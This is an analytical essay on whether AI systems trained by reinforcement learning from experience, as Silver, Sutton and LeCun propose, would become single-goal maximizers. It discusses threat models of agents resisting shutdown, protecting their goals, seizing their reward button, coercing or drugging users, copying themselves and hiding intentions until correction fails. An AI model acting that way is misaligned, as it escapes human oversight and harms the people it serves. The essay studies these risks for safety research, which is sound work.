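# Would learning from experience, instead of from human text, turn AI systems into unified goal maximizers?

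## The optimizer picture, and why language models cast doubt on it

The optimizer picture is the view that an advanced AI system would pursue a single goal over a long horizon and keep that goal in unfamiliar situations. It took shape in the 2000s and early 2010s, before anyone had built a capable general system, and much of the concern that AI could endanger humanity grew out of it. The first such systems were language models, which get most of their ability from learning to predict human-written text and don't behave much like single-minded maximizers. Several prominent researchers now want to move AI towards experience-driven learning, in which most of a system's ability comes from acting and observing the results. This raises the question of whether systems trained that way would fit the optimizer picture.

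### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. For example, software might learn to control the heating in a house. The software is the agent, and the house, the weather and the family make up its environment. Every half hour the agent reads the clock and the living-room thermometer, switches the boiler on or off, and receives a number, the reward. A programmer wrote the reward function, the rule that produces this number. It might subtract one point for each half hour the boiler burns gas and add three points if the thermometer shows 20 degrees when the family comes downstairs at seven. At first the agent switches the boiler on or off more or less at random. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that choices that led to high scores become more frequent.

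Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, describe several more parts. The policy is the mapping from situations to actions, here from time and temperature to "on" or "off". The value function, also called the critic, is a learned estimate of the reward still to come. A warm house at six in the morning brings no reward then, but its value is high because the three points are only an hour away. Some agents also have a world model, which is a learned predictor of what happens next given an action. It might predict that the house will reach 20 degrees by seven if the boiler is turned on now. Model-free RL adjusts the policy directly from the scores, while model-based RL uses the world model to compare possible actions before the agent takes one.

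How far ahead the agent looks depends on discounting. Most RL systems add up future rewards as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward more with each step of delay. Suppose half an hour of heating at five o'clock loses one point and secures the three points at seven, four steps later. With γ at 0.5, those three points are worth 3 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.19, at five o'clock, so the boiler stays off. With γ at 0.99, they are worth 2.88, so the boiler goes on. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that tasks without a fixed end have no uniquely correct discount, so somebody has to choose one.

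### Where the picture came from

The optimizer picture concerns goal-directed systems that understand the world well enough to affect anything in it, including themselves. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) sets out to show that a machine with harmless goals can still be harmful. The best-known early example is a chess robot, which Omohundro discussed in a talk whose transcript he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The robot's only goal is to win chess games. It can't win if it is unplugged, so if it can foresee the effects of its actions, it will try to stop people from unplugging it. More computing power would help it play better, so it will also try to get more, by breaking into other machines if necessary. Both behaviours follow from the robot's goal and foresight, even though no programmer made it hostile.

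Omohundro also argued that an advanced system should end up with a single goal. If its designers want it to play both chess and checkers, it needs some way to weigh one against the other. Economists represent these trade-offs with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. A classic theorem holds that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can be exploited. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel among the three without ending up better off. Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them until it behaved like the rational agent of economics.

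This step is weaker than it looks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom agreed with much of Omohundro's conclusion, but noted in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that declines to bet, loses little by holding inconsistent probabilities and saves some effort. He was writing about beliefs, but his point also seems to apply to circular preferences that nobody can exploit.

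Bostrom's own case rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal (a goal that the agent pursues for its own sake), so great intelligence is no guarantee of concern for people. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will still pursue many of the same intermediate ones:

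- If the goal lies some way in the future, the agent can usually do more for it by still being around then. That is a reason to avoid shutdown.
- If the agent later has a different goal, it will stop working for its present one. That is a reason to resist changes to its goal.
- Energy, matter and computing power help with nearly everything. That is a reason to acquire them.

Even an agent with a modest goal can have reason to keep using resources. In Bostrom's example, an agent that has made exactly 32 paperclips, as required, can use more resources to check the count again and again, and it has no reason to stop so long as nothing else is worth more to it. He also listed exceptions, noting that an agent might alter its own goals to make itself trustworthy in a bargain, and that an agent with strong rivals or poor technology may gain too little from expanding to make it worthwhile. He disliked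 Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, for example, without having a drive to do it.

Bostrom continued the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), he supposed that a superintelligent AI could have final goals that are "dynamically stable and overwhelming". Such an AI could be possible without being likely. Betz's formal reconstruction of the book's central argument, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), lists a further premise that the machine has the cognitive and physical means to bring the Earth's resources, including humans, under its control. The argument must assume this capability separately because it does not follow from the system's goals.

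The picture also has a mathematical form. AIXI is a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised as a definition of ideal intelligence. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) he describes it as maximizing its expected total future reward. In simplified form, AIXI gives each possible plan the score

Σ_q 2^(−length of q) × (r_k + … + r_m)

where q runs over all the computer programs that could have produced everything the agent has observed so far, the r's are the rewards that the plan would earn if q were the true environment, k is the present step and m the last one. Short programs count for much more than long ones. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, observes what happens, discards the programs that predicted something else, and calculates again. Its world model is this weighted collection of programs, and everything it does serves one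 sum of rewards.

AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it, and Genewein and colleagues (Hutter is one of them) concede that practical algorithms that scale have yet to be found. They also note that the standard theory places the agent outside the world it reasons about, so AIXI cannot represent itself as part of that world. This makes it an awkward model for a machine that guards its own hardware. AIXI shows what pure reward maximization would be, but it gives no evidence that any training method produces it.

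### Three properties, and a separate claim about reward

Omohundro, Bostrom and the theory of AIXI have three assumptions about a mature AI system in common:

1. One goal governs all its behaviour. The goal can have many ingredients, such as chess and checkers together, provided that one ranking of outcomes settles every trade-off in every task.
2. The goal reaches far beyond the current task.
3. The goal holds in unfamiliar situations, even if the system's behaviour there changes completely.

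The third property follows almost automatically if a programmer writes the goal into the machine, as with Omohundro's robot. It does not follow so easily for a trained network, because training keeps whatever internal tendencies scored well, and different tendencies can score equally well. For example, a heating agent trained only in January may have learned to keep the room at 20 degrees or to run the boiler before breakfast. In July, those tendencies would lead to different behavior. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that only coincided with the reward during training. Bostrom's argument that agents protect their goals does not solve this problem, because it applies only once an agent has a definite goal.

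A fourth claim often accompanies these three: that the goal of an agent trained by RL is the reward itself. Pursuing reward in this way is usually called reward seeking. In the heating example, the agent would pursue the three points rather than a warm room, so holding a hot-water bottle against the thermometer would achieve its goal just as well. Omohundro saw the issue but thought it depended on how the designers wrote the goal. A robot built to maximize the number in its internal win counter has a strong reason to increase the number without playing chess, but a robot built to win actual games does not.

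Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, are more pessimistic. If designers reward an agent because they like some state of the world, and leave it to work out what they liked, it may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward. In their words, "no observation can refute that", and an agent that draws this conclusion has an incentive to take control of its own reward. Others, notably the researcher Alex Turner, deny that training on reward normally produces an agent that seeks reward.

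The safety concern does not depend on who is right about this. In its classic form, the concern is that a machine will gather power and prevent people from correcting it, and a robot that wants real victories resists being shut down as firmly as one that wants a high score. The three properties do matter. A system with unrelated goals in different tasks has no common purpose for which to save up money or influence. A system whose goal ends with the task has little reason to keep itself running afterward. If the goal breaks down in unfamiliar circumstances, it will probably break down when the system could actually take power, because no training run will have included that situation. Systems that lack one of the properties can still do serious damage, but the damage would not add up to the sustained campaign that the classic argument requires.

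The danger also requires a goal that leaves out human interests. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argued that the chess robot becomes a killer because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. A machine that valued human welfare in the right way could have all three properties and do good with them. Bostrom thought designers might manage to build such a machine, but that it would probably be easier to build one whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. He also warned against being reassured by good behaviour, because the pi machine would cooperate while that yielded more digits and turn against people as soon as it did not. Its behaviour can therefore change even though its goal stays the same.

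### Text predictors

Language models learn differently. In pretraining, the first stage, developers give a network a stretch of human-written text and have it assign a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or part of one). They then adjust the network to give the actual next word a higher probability. The adjustment reduces a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 if the network gave the actual word one chance in two and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. To generate text, the network samples a word from its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

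Pretraining is a form of imitative learning, which means learning to act by reproducing recorded behaviour. The heating controller's score depended on the effects of its actions. In pretraining, the text already exists, so the network's outputs can't change what comes next or affect its score through their consequences. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, stresses how odd it is that seeing "a" as the next letter directly makes the network more likely to produce "a", without any desire to imitate. An RL agent that observes people learns facts about them, but whether it acts like them depends on whether doing so is rewarded.

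The training text also comes from many different people. To predict it well, a network has to continue a physics lecture, an argument on a forum and a villain's speech in a thriller, and it will carry on in any of these voices if a user supplies the opening. That fits all three properties poorly. The goals on display belong to the current character, and a new opening brings a new character with other goals. Those goals rarely extend past the end of the text. And an unusual prompt can knock a chatbot out of the helpful character its developers trained into it. Byrnes mentions jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and the threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote to users. Such episodes are not reassuring, but they look more like signs of an unstable character than of one fixed goal that had been hidden.

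Language models therefore showed that a system can be highly capable without obviously having the three properties. That undercuts the expectation that highly capable systems will also pursue a single goal. It doesn't undercut instrumental convergence, because Bostrom's thesis concerns agents that do have far-reaching goals. Imitating humans doesn't rule out such goals either, since some human writers make long plans and stick to them, and a good enough predictor can reproduce that.

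After pretraining, developers also train language models with RL, partly on ratings of their answers and more recently on tasks with checkable results, where reward hacking (scoring well by behaviour the designers did not intend) becomes a concern. Byrnes still credits imitation with 99% of the models' ability. In his example of a hard mathematical proof, which uses numbers he calls somewhat made up, the chance of a correct answer is 10⁻⁵⁰ in an untrained network, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after all the RL. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95% of that improvement. For a user, though, RL turns a model that almost never finds the proof into one that finds it nearly a third of the time. Byrnes says the 99% figure is a rule of thumb that may fail if developers scale up RL far enough, and that concern about scheming should then rise with it.

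Genewein and colleagues offer another reason to think the doubt may be temporary. AIXI consists of a predictor and a planner that uses the predictions to maximize reward. They suggest that pretraining on internet-scale text can count as a rough, resource-bounded version of the predictor, and that the next step in the AIXI recipe would be to add explicit planning and decision-making. They say it is an open question how far RL already teaches language models to do this implicitly. Since the three properties come from the planner and the sum of rewards it maximizes, a language model could lack them only because its builders have so far concentrated on the predictor.

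Some researchers want to go well beyond adding RL to a text predictor. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in RL, propose agents that learn chiefly from rewards measured in the world, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, proposes systems that plan with a learned world model. If learning from experience supplied most of a system's ability, would the system have a single, far-reaching and persistent goal, and would that goal exclude concern for people? And how likely is this shift, when language models already work so well? Someone could answer yes to the first question and still think the shift is unlikely. Byrnes thinks that today's language models are mostly not scheming and that the systems he expects to replace them will be ruthless by default, so a good part of his worry depends on the replacement happening.

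## Silver and Sutton's proposal: agents trained on rewards measured in the world

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a short essay by Silver and Sutton from April 2025, is the best-known case for experience-driven learning. They predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own interactions with the world. The essay is a preprint of a book chapter and reports no new experiments. It is good evidence of what Silver and Sutton want to build and which goals they want their agents to have, but it can't show which goals a trained agent would end up with.

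### The case against relying on human data

Silver and Sutton think that human data is running out and that it limits what an agent can learn. In mathematics, coding and science, they write, developers have already used most of the data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. Human writing also doesn't contain the theorems and technologies that people have yet to discover. They imagine that an agent that learned to reason from the people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one that learned from the people of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton think an agent must do the same or become an echo chamber of what humans already believe.

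Learning from experience would avoid both limits, because an agent generates more challenging data as it improves. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs from human mathematicians and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

These arguments support adding experience to human data more than dropping human data. AlphaProof started from human proofs, and a model pretrained on text can also run experiments. A system trained on both might keep some of the human character that comes with imitation, so it matters how much of what it learned by imitation survives.

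The essay sketches a chronology of AI, with an impressionistic curve showing the share of the field's effort and computing power devoted to RL. In the "era of simulation", RL systems mastered board games and video games, which were closed problems with precise rewards. Researchers then largely set this approach aside in the "era of human data", because language models could do so many more things. Silver and Sutton think the field lost an agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself, and they expect the "era of experience" to combine that ability with the breadth of language models. Agents would then have to learn in the world, where there are many vague rewards, instead of in closed games with one exact reward.

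### "Reward is enough"

Silver and Sutton had already argued that one reward could produce a very wide range of abilities. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". A squirrel rewarded for being less hungry has to recognize good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence would all come from the pursuit of food. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need a similar list of abilities, including persuading small children to make less mess.

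The 2021 hypothesis differs from the older reward hypothesis, which holds that a reward can represent any goal. A programmer who wanted a robot to recognize spoons could reward it for recognizing them, and its success would be unsurprising. Under the 2021 hypothesis, a robot rewarded for keeping the kitchen clean would learn to recognize spoons because cleaning requires it.

Silver and colleagues also suggest that the choice of reward may matter little for intelligence, since a squirrel would need much the same abilities to minimize pain as to maximize its offspring. They describe the ability to generate intelligence as often "orthogonal to the goal", which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and worrying for the same reason. If almost any reward in a rich enough environment produces a capable agent, its designers can infer very little from its capability about whether they chose a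 good reward.

The hypothesis does not establish that a trained agent has one goal. A squirrel might behave as if it were maximizing food while having separate urges to dig, hoard and chase rivals that together keep it fed. The evidence for the hypothesis is also thin. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), the data scientist Herbert Roitblat accused Silver and colleagues of confirmation bias, because they reported cases that fitted their hypothesis without considering other explanations. He added that they had overlooked the assumptions built into their own models, without which the systems would show no intelligence. Their strongest example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess. It earned +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game, but it played in a small world with exact rules.

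### What each feature would contribute

The 2025 essay describes four features of the new agents. Some contribute much more than others to the three properties of the optimizer picture: unity, a long horizon and persistence.

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from long streams of experience. A chatbot typically answers a question and carries little or nothing over to the next conversation. Their health agent would instead follow a user's sleep, activity and diet for months, and a science agent might spend years looking for a new material. Such an agent would take steps that bring no immediate benefit, or even do some harm in the short term, if they lead to greater success later. This directly gives the agent a long horizon, though the discount rate still determines how much a distant reward counts.

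A stream also lets the agent keep learning, which affects whether its goal persists. If the heating agent trained in January kept learning, it would adjust to new rewards in July, which should shrink any gap between its learned goal and the reward. But continued learning could also change its goal in ways nobody chose.

The second feature is richer actions and observations. The agents would run code, use a computer as a person does, operate a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. This gives an agent more means to act, which is one thing the classic argument requires, but it does not give the agent a single goal or a long-term one.

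The third feature is grounded rewards, which are based on what happens after an agent acts. Developers of language models often ask a person to judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and they think it stops an agent from finding strategies that the judge doesn't appreciate. People can still provide grounded rewards. A user who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty provides one, but an expert who predicts from the recipe that it will be tasty does not. Other possible signals include profit, exam results, carbon dioxide levels and energy consumption. If one signal of this kind covered everything an agent did throughout its life, the training would push it towards a single goal.

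Finally, the agents would plan and reason in ways that need not resemble human thought. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thinking, and they suggest that agents could use a world model. A health assistant might consider recommending a gym or a podcast, predict how each would change the user's heart rate and sleep, and then predict the resulting reward. This kind of planning favours a unified goal, because the agent compares very different actions by a single number, their predicted reward. The agent could also pursue that goal in unfamiliar situations, since it can evaluate actions it has never tried, as long as its predictions remain accurate there.

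### How users would set the reward

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that pursuing a single reward does not appear to suit a general-purpose AI that people can steer towards whatever they want. They suggest letting the user shape the reward, and present this as one of several possible approaches.

Suppose a user types "improve my fitness". A neural network selects the relevant measurements from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and combines them into one number, the reward. A simple version might give one point for every thousand steps, one for every hour of sleep and one for each beat per minute that the user's resting heart rate is below 70. On a day with 8,000 steps, seven hours of sleep and a heart rate of 68, the agent receives 8 + 7 + 2 = 17 points. It learns that an early alarm and a long walk produce 14,000 steps and five hours of sleep, which at the same heart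 rate is worth 14 + 5 + 2 = 21 points, so it starts to recommend early alarms.

After a week the user is exhausted and says they are dissatisfied. That feedback adjusts the network that calculates the reward. If an hour of sleep now earns four points, the first kind of day is worth 38 points (8 + 28 + 2) and the second 36 (14 + 20 + 2), so the agent learns to let the user sleep. If the user later asks for help with Spanish, the network can base the reward on exam results instead.

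Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimization. If w stands for the network's adjustable settings (here the three weights), the two levels are:

- **Lower level:** find the policy π(w) that earns the largest total reward under settings w.
- **Upper level:** find the settings w for which an agent following π(w) gets the best feedback from the user.

The upper level needs little human data, because an occasional complaint can redirect a great deal of learning at the lower level.

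On this description, the agent doesn't have one fixed goal. It works on fitness until the user wants something else, and the user can correct the goal at any time. This is the strongest evidence in the essay against the view that such an agent would be a unified goal maximizer. But in a footnote, Silver and Sutton offer another reading, in which the user's feedback is a "singular reward function" and the agent constructs the fitness score only to help it earn good feedback. On that reading, the agent has one permanent goal, earning good feedback, and fitness and Spanish are means to it.

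The two readings create different incentives for an agent that can plan far ahead. If its goal is the present fitness score, it can foresee that the user may change the score and, by Bostrom's argument about protecting goals, has a reason to prevent this. If its goal is good feedback, it has no reason to resist a new fitness score, but it does have a reason to influence the feedback. Revisable goals are reassuring only if the agent does not plan around the revision, and the two-level scheme does not ensure that.

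### The safety case

Silver and Sutton admit that experience-driven learning will increase certain safety risks. People have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts by itself for long periods, so the agent needs to meet a high standard of trust. Moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may also make systems harder to interpret. But they also suggest three possible benefits.

Silver and Sutton first argue that an agent that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change. It could work around broken hardware, adjust to a pandemic, or notice that its behaviour worries people and change that behaviour. But an agent that notices distress also needs a reason to respond to it, and in their design that reason has to come from the reward. An agent that learns to work around a hardware fault could also learn to work around an off switch, unless its reward distinguishes the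 two.

Their second argument is that people can correct a bad reward function by trial and error. An agent told to make paperclips need not turn the whole Earth into them, because signs of human concern would change the reward first. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people set goals for one another and adjust them when somebody games the system. They add that, as with people, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

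The third benefit is that experience in the world takes time to gather, which may slow AI self-improvement. Even a drug designed by an AI still requires trials that nobody can finish overnight. This argument holds for drugs and much of engineering, but it is weaker for mathematics and software, where an agent can gain experience as fast as its computers run. AlphaProof's 100 million proofs required no laboratory, and improving AI largely consists of writing software.

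### Byrnes's reply

Most of the safety case therefore rests on correcting the reward. Within weeks, Byrnes (2025) criticized that part of the proposal in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably consist of RL agents of roughly this kind, but he doesn't think they have a workable way to steer such agents.

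Byrnes argues that a very capable agent maximizing the fitness reward could force the user to do cardio training "on pain of death" and prevent anyone from switching it off. It could attach a step-counting wearable to a paint shaker, or drug the user if the reward counts hours of sleep. The Spanish goal is no safer, because an agent with five years to raise an exam result could bribe whoever runs the exam, or copy itself and earn or steal money around the world in case the money helped pay for tutors or research into teaching methods.

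Silver had discussed the paperclip problem on DeepMind's podcast. He said he did not claim to have the answers, but that a system whose overall goal was human well-being could read people's signals of distress and happiness and change course. Byrnes replies that the system could also get happier signals by coercing people or modifying them. He challenges Silver to write down a reward function for human well-being, and promises to explain how an agent could game it.

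Byrnes then considers the two-level scheme, though he says he may have misunderstood it because the description is vague. He pictures a user pressing a "good" or "bad" button, and a small learning system that uses the presses to set 100 weights on measurements such as body mass index, company profits and Facebook likes. Each setting of the weights is a possible reward function for the main agent, and Byrnes calls the set of them "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every one would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, a clever method for choosing among them does not help.

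The argument is sound if every option is bad. Byrnes makes that plausible for weighted sums of simple measurements, but Silver and Sutton allow any neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user, which could represent something much closer to what the user wants. Such a network would be hard to find because the upper level selects networks by user feedback. A network that captures the user's welfare and one that captures only the user's expressed approval will look equally good until an agent finds a way to gain approval without improving the user's welfare.

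Most of Byrnes's examples also require an agent that can coerce people and escape control. For a weaker agent, sensible advice may be the best available way to raise the score. Byrnes accepts this. He writes that developers of RL systems have a working routine of training an agent, seeing what it does, switching it off if they dislike the result, and changing the reward. This is essentially Silver and Sutton's second safety argument. He expects the routine to keep working, and to keep producing impressive and profitable agents, until an agent can plan well enough to treat its programmers' corrections as an obstacle. It may then hide its intentions until correction is no longer possible.

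In the comments, a reader suggested that the problem might limit itself. If agents cheat on every measure, they will write papers that look good and code that doesn't work, and companies won't get highly capable systems until they learn to specify rewards properly. Byrnes replied that an owner could ask an agent to make a billion dollars and press a reward button only after checking that the money is real. An agent that can learn from such rare rewards would become very good at making money without anyone having solved the deeper problem, and the arrangement would last until the agent could seize the button. The disagreement depends on how often people can verify success after the fact. They can usually verify a bank balance, but Byrnes concedes that they often can't verify research on AI safety, where experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are correct.

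Byrnes also considers making the reward short-term, so that the agent improves the user's fitness only over the next hour. This would remove most of the motive to gather power, but also the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton regard as a main attraction. He points out that another group at DeepMind, working on a training method called MONA, treats long-term strategies that humans cannot understand as a danger to avoid, while Silver and Sutton welcome them. He reluctantly sides with Silver and Sutton on capability, since he too thinks general AI probably needs long-term goals.

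Byrnes is more confident about what the agents would want than these examples justify. They show that dangerous behaviour could earn a high reward, but concluding that an agent would want to behave that way also requires a claim about how training forms motives. Byrnes recognizes that an agent plans with its learned value function, which can differ from the reward in new situations, but he sees no reason to expect that difference to cancel out the faults in the reward. He also argues more generally that RL agents, unlike language models, do not pick up human kindness by imitation. He thinks a good reward function probably exists but that nobody, himself included, knows how to write it. In December 2025 he followed up with *We need a field of Reward Function Design*.

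### Sutton's answer

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025. In his talks, Sutton mostly questions whether fear of AI is justified. Byrnes quotes a talk in which Sutton asked whether AIs are threatening us and answered, "They don't even exist yet." Byrnes objects that Silver and Sutton's essay uses the algorithms of future agents to make detailed predictions about them, and that the same method should apply to their motives.

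Sutton also thinks humans and AIs could live together well. At a 2023 event described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said there was no need to presume that letting AI systems set their own goals would be catastrophic. People with different goals find common ground, and he thought AIs could too. In a 2025 keynote in Edmonton he called this "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. That September he recommended it as more robust than a common purpose, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

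This position accepts more of the optimizer picture than the essay does, because the AIs have their own goals instead of ones that users set and revise. Sutton disagrees that such goals lead to disaster. But cooperation between parties with different goals is stable only while each gains more from it than from taking what the other has. Byrnes gives the example of European colonists in the Americas, who could have profited from trade but often profited more from conquest. Sutton's answer may hold if many AIs and people keep one another in check, but it doesn't explain why the fitness agent would not coerce its user.

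### OaK and the superlearners

Both men have since described more specific plans, which rely less on human data than the essay does. Sutton's is OaK, short for Options and Knowledge, which he presented in 2025 as an outline of how superintelligence could arise from an agent's experience. It is a model-based RL design in which every component keeps learning, and the agent creates its own subgoals in five steps. A kitchen robot might do the following:

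1. It forms a new feature, such as "the pan is soaking".
2. It sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about.
3. It learns an option, which is a policy for the subtask together with a rule for when to stop.
4. It learns a model of what the option leads to, such as a pan that is easy to clean 20 minutes later.
5. It plans with that model, treating "soak the pan" as a single step.

OaK lets the agent plan in larger steps and so look further ahead. The agent also accumulates a great many subgoals, which could make it less unified, but they are meant to serve one reward. In Sutton's work on subtasks, each subtask keeps the original reward and adds a bonus for reaching a particular feature. A robot that loses reward for a wet floor therefore has a reason not to flood the kitchen while soaking a pan.

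That reward is also simpler than the one in the essay. Sutton's earlier slides, *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, describe reward as a special scalar part of what the agent senses. OaK keeps this classical form and has no counterpart to the network that users adjust, which is the essay's best reason to doubt that the agents would have one fixed goal. The builder of an OaK agent could still choose a reward that depends on human feedback, but the architecture does not require it.

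OaK also differs from the essay in its approach to pretraining. The essay describes today's technology as a strong enough foundation and allows an agent to use language-model computations when it plans. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton rejected the view that pretraining gives an agent a good starting point. He and the researcher Khurram Javed discuss a related complaint, that AI models stop learning, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

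Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to build what it calls a superlearner. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes the approach as reinforcement learning from a clean base, with "no pre-training, no human data to shortcut the system". This is an investor's announcement, not a technical description, but it describes a much sharper break from human data than the essay does, since the essay's leading example first learned from human proofs. A system built this way would inherit no characters from human text, so any goals it had would have to come from its reward, its environment and its built-in design.

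Silver and Sutton remark that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that human interaction is part of that experience. A superlearner could likewise receive instructions and feedback from its users. But it would have no human writing to learn from, so it would have to find out from the results of its own attempts what "improve my fitness" means and which ways of doing so a person would never accept.

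## LeCun's proposal: planning with a learned world model and built-in costs

Like Silver and Sutton, Yann LeCun doubts that imitating human text will lead to human-level AI, but he wants much less reinforcement learning than they do. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), he asks how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when self-driving systems remain less reliable after millions of simulated trials. He answers that the teenager already has a world model, learned mostly by watching, and can foresee that a car taking a bend too fast will skid. He calls the work a position paper and reports no experiments, so it shows which goals he would build into an agent but not how a finished agent would behave.

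### The parts of the agent

To fetch a cup of coffee, a household robot built to LeCun's design would use its perception module to turn camera images into an estimate of the current state of the world. The world model predicts how that state would change if the robot took certain actions. The cost module rates the robot's "discomfort" in each state with a number that LeCun calls energy, and the actor searches for the actions with the lowest predicted energy. A short-term memory stores past states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

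The cost module has two parts. Engineers hard-wire the intrinsic cost, and training never changes it. It might be high when the battery is low or the robot stands near a fire, and low when people nearby are happy. The critic is trainable. It learns from the stored record to predict future intrinsic costs, much as a value function predicts future reward. The energy of a state s is a weighted sum:

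C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

The IC terms are intrinsic costs, the TC terms come from the critic, and the configurator sets the weights u and v. By changing the weights, it can make the robot focus on the coffee now and its battery later.

When the robot has to think about what to do, it goes through a loop:

1. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
2. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
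3. The cost module adds up the energies of those states.
4. The actor adjusts the sequence to lower the total, and repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has a low-cost plan.
5. The robot carries out the first action or two, observes the result and plans again.

Engineers call this model predictive control. Replanning after every step limits the damage from bad predictions. If the cup slips in the robot's grip, the next plan starts from the cup's new position.

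The loop is slow, and the robot can plan only one task at a time. LeCun therefore adds a policy network that learns to reproduce the actions the planner chose. The robot can then handle familiar tasks by reflex and save planning for new ones.

### Predicting in representation space

LeCun regards building the world model as the main obstacle. A model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to fill in details that nobody can predict, such as the position of every leaf on the trees beside a road. His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Encoders turn a video clip and the clip that follows it into lists of numbers, called representations. A predictor then estimates the second representation from the first. The encoders can leave out the leaves' positions, because training penalizes only errors in the predicted representation, not in the pixels.

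If the encoders produced the same representation for every clip, the predictor would always be right, but the representation would contain no information about the clips. Training therefore also has to keep the representations informative.

LeCun wants to stack JEPAs so that the higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a cook making crêpes. One can predict that the cook will fetch flour, milk and eggs and later flip the crêpe, but one can predict the exact path of the cook's hands only a moment ahead.

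### V-JEPA 2

Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta, including LeCun, built a working version of part of this design in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding patches of each clip and having the model predict their representations. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and a record of the arm's movements. This network predicts how the video's representation will change after a given movement. Its training used no reward and no labels for the arm's task or whether the attempt succeeded.

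To set a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The planner then looks for the actions a₁ … a_T that minimize

‖P(a₁ … a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

Here z represents the current camera image, s is the position of the arm, P is the predicted representation after the actions, and z_g represents the photograph. The bars stand for the total absolute difference. In one set of tests, the planner sampled 800 candidate movements, drew new samples around the best ones, and did this ten times. This took 16 seconds per movement. The arm then made the chosen movement, and the planner started again.

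Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot actions, after fine-tuning Octo on data from the same type of arm.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
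| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Each percentage is based on only 20 trials, but the planner clearly did better at most tasks that involved handling an object. The researchers also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that predicts by generating video. It needed four minutes per movement, even with a tenth as many samples, and never completed a pick-and-place task. This supports LeCun's case for predicting representations.

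The system still needed human help with tasks that took several stages. To have it pick up and place an object, the researchers supplied two extra photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and set how many steps the planner would spend on each. Assran and colleagues explain that as plans get longer, prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. The researchers also tried camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

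The survey *World Models* (2026) identifies the absence of task-specific training and reward as the critical feature of V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA 2-AC also lacks an intrinsic cost, a critic and a configurator, which matters as much to whether such a system would become a unified goal maximizer. Its only goal is to match a photograph, and a new photograph replaces that goal. It is good evidence that an agent can plan with a world model learned mainly from video, but it does not test built-in drives or long-term goals.

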